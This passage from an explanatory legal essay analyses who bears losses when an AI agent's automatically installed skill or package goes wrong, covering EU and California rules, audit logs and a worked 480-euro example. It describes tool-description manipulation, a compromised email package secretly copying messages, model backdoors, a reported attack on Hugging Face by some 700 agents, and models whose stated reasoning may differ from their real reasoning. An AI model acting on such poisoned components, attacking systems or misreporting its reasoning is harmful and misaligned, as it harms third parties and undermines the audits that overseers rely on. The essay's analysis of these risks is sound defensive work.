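That second company could still be liable for the agent itself. When a court assesses a product's safety, it must consider the product's ability to acquire new features. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An agent that installs strangers' skills without checking them may be defective even if most of those skills are fine.

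The Directive also limits the defences a maker can use. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if an update within the maker's control introduced it. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability for a defective product, though the injured person's own carelessness can. Terms of use can't exclude or cap what the maker owes an injured person. But a manufacturer may agree with a small software firm not to seek reimbursement from the firm after compensating an injured person.

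The Directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. Ana's firm is a company that lost money, so the Directive gives it no claim against anyone.

### California and the excuse that the AI did it

Since January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that others were at fault.

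The section doesn't by itself make anyone liable, so a claimant still needs a ground for the claim, such as negligence. *AB 316*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill behind the section, summarises the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. If the bookkeeping company in the earlier example had paid the wrong account, it could not argue in its defence that its agent chose the skill, but it could argue that the skill's author was careless or that no reasonable company would have foreseen the change.

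This also rules out one use of Burgess's suggestion that responsibility could extend to AI agents when it is impractical to trace it to people. A defendant in a California court can't escape liability by blaming the agent. That seems sensible while agents have no money of their own, because otherwise a company could avoid paying for harm by giving its software more freedom.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, in a case that may clarify what developers owe to outsiders. The complaint describes an intrusion by about 700 agents that lasted some two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). California is suing under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and seeks court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged violations. The state's attorney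 general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The court hasn't decided any of this. The agents were OpenAI's own, so a ruling may bear more on supervising agents than on the suppliers of their components.

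Congress hasn't settled the matter either. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Even if the draft became law, it might not help Ana's firm, which runs the agent and so may not count as a third party.

### Records that separate the possible causes

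Most of these rules depend on knowing what went wrong. The firm has a different claim, or none, depending on whether the model made a bad decision, someone manipulated a tool's description, or a package contained malicious code. The bank's records show the same payment in each case. To tell the cases apart, investigators need to know what entered and left each component.

| Possible cause | Record that would point to it |
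|---|---|
| The model made a mistake | The full text the model received, with the right number in it, and an output with a different number |
| Someone manipulated a tool's description | The description as the model received it, and the different version that the firm approved |
| The skill contained a wrong number | The skill's files as they were at the time of the payment |
| Someone compromised a package | The package's hash, with a correct input and a wrong output |
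| A remote service returned a wrong value | The saved request and response, and the correct value from another source |

A changed description doesn't prove that the change caused the payment. Investigators can test this by rerunning the model on the same text, with the altered description in some runs and the approved one in others. If the agent pays the wrong account in 18 of 20 runs with the altered description but in only one of 20 with the approved one, the altered description is very probably the cause. If it pays the wrong account in five of 20 runs with either description, the fault is more likely in the model or in something else common to both sets of runs.

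The test requires the same model. If the firm used a hosted model that the supplier has since replaced, the new model's answers are weak evidence of how the old one would have answered. A backdoor can also look like an ordinary mistake unless somebody recognises the trigger in the saved text.

A complete log is a valuable target for thieves, because the text that the model received may include half of Ana's mailbox. The firm could instead store hashes of the emails and leave the originals where they are. The hashes would later prove which version of an email the agent had read, as long as nobody had deleted the original.

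### Where logs fall short

Ordinary logs often don't show who acted, which is the first thing to establish. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that if an agent uses a person's credentials, every log records its actions as that person's. If Ana's agent logs in to the bank as Ana, the bank's records show that Ana sent the 480 euros. Giving the agent its own credentials and recording each delegation avoids this.

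A log is also weak evidence if the party under suspicion wrote it and stores it. Oswal and Cadeddu's system links each record to the previous ones by hash, signs it and lets customers check an exported copy with an independent tool. Anyone who controls both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the records and sign them again. A customer with an earlier export could then prove that the records had changed, but could not prevent the change.

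Genuine records can still mislead if some are missing. A log might contain every payment, correctly signed, but not the update that changed the account number. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend that an exported log state which period it covers and whether it is complete, and that the software mark it incomplete if it can't determine this. They admit their own system once got this wrong.

A complete and genuine log of an agent's actions may also fail to show that somebody has replaced one of its packages, and that the agent is no longer what its operator thinks it is. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. It behaved correctly for fifteen releases, until one added line of code began copying every outgoing message to an attacker. A log of sent emails would have looked normal before and after the change. To find the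 cause, an investigator would need to know which release was running when each message was sent, and what that release contained.

Lotfi and colleagues note that identifiers and activity logs for agents are neither standardised nor mandatory. They also think agents could become easier to audit than the human processes they replace, because software can record each step as it happens. That seems right for an agent's actions but less so for its reasons, since the reasoning a model writes out may not be the reasoning it used.

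The firm's records don't cover its suppliers' systems, so they can show that version 12 of the skill introduced the new number, but not who published it. The registry and the skill's author hold that evidence, and they may not have to keep it or share it with the firm. Public authorities have more influence. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general directed OpenAI to preserve all related material, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

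The Directive gives injured people some help with evidence. If a claim is plausible, the court can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't. It must also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law required. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption. These rules apply only to claims under the Directive, so they don't help Ana's firm.

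### Who bears the 480 euros

Suppose the records show that the skill's author entered the wrong account number by mistake and that the recipient has disappeared. The author is a hobbyist who gives the skill away, and the agent installed the update automatically. The table shows who would bear the loss under each rule and what would happen if one fact were different.

| Rule | Free skill, automatic update | Paid skill instead | Approved update instead |
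|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream Principle | The firm | The firm, unless the author made less than a best effort | The firm |
| Full liability for suppliers | The author | The author | The author, perhaps with a reduction if the firm missed an obvious error |
| Subagency | The firm, because it runs its own agent | The firm | The firm |
| Negligence | The firm, unless it can show that the author owed it a duty of care | Possibly shared | Depends on what the firm could see when it approved |
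| Contract | The firm, if the licence excludes liability | The author, up to any limit in the contract | The firm |
| Product Liability Directive | The firm, because it has no claim | The firm | The firm |

Payment matters mainly because it creates a contract. Free software usually comes "as is", with a disclaimer of liability. A paid skill might come with a promise to test each version or to announce changes, but suppliers often limit their liability even then. Suppose a skill costs 10 euros a month and the contract limits liability to a year's fees. If the skill causes a loss of 480 euros, the supplier pays 120 and the firm bears the other 360.

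A negligence claim could shift more of the loss, but many legal systems restrict such claims when the harm is purely financial. If a court allowed the claim and put 60% of the fault on the firm, the author would owe 192 euros. A hobbyist might not have the money, and either side's legal costs could easily exceed the whole 480 euros.

A court should care more about whether anyone at the firm could have noticed the change than about whether somebody approved the update. An employee who saw the old and new account numbers side by side and didn't check them was careless. But if the employee saw only a request to install version 12, it told them almost nothing, and people approve nearly all such requests anyway. A firm that accepts updates automatically has also made a choice, just earlier and for every version at once. To show that nobody could have noticed the change, the firm would need a record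 of what the request displayed.

If a thief had published the update through the author's account, the thief would owe the full amount but would probably be impossible to find. The author would have a better defence, and the firm would have to show that the author had been careless with the account.

The results differ more for other kinds of harm. Suppose Ana buys a similar agent for use at home in 2027, and a faulty update to a newly released skill deletes her family photographs. The Directive applies because she is a private person who has lost personal data. If she paid for the skill and a court accepts that it is a product, its author is liable whatever the terms of use say, even though a later update introduced the defect. If the author is a hobbyist who gave the skill away as open source, the author is exempt, and Ana would have to show that the agent's maker had consented to the skill's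 integration or that the agent itself was defective.

Approving the update wouldn't end her claim in either case, but a court could reduce the award if she had been careless. If she can restore a backup at no cost, she may have no material loss to claim.
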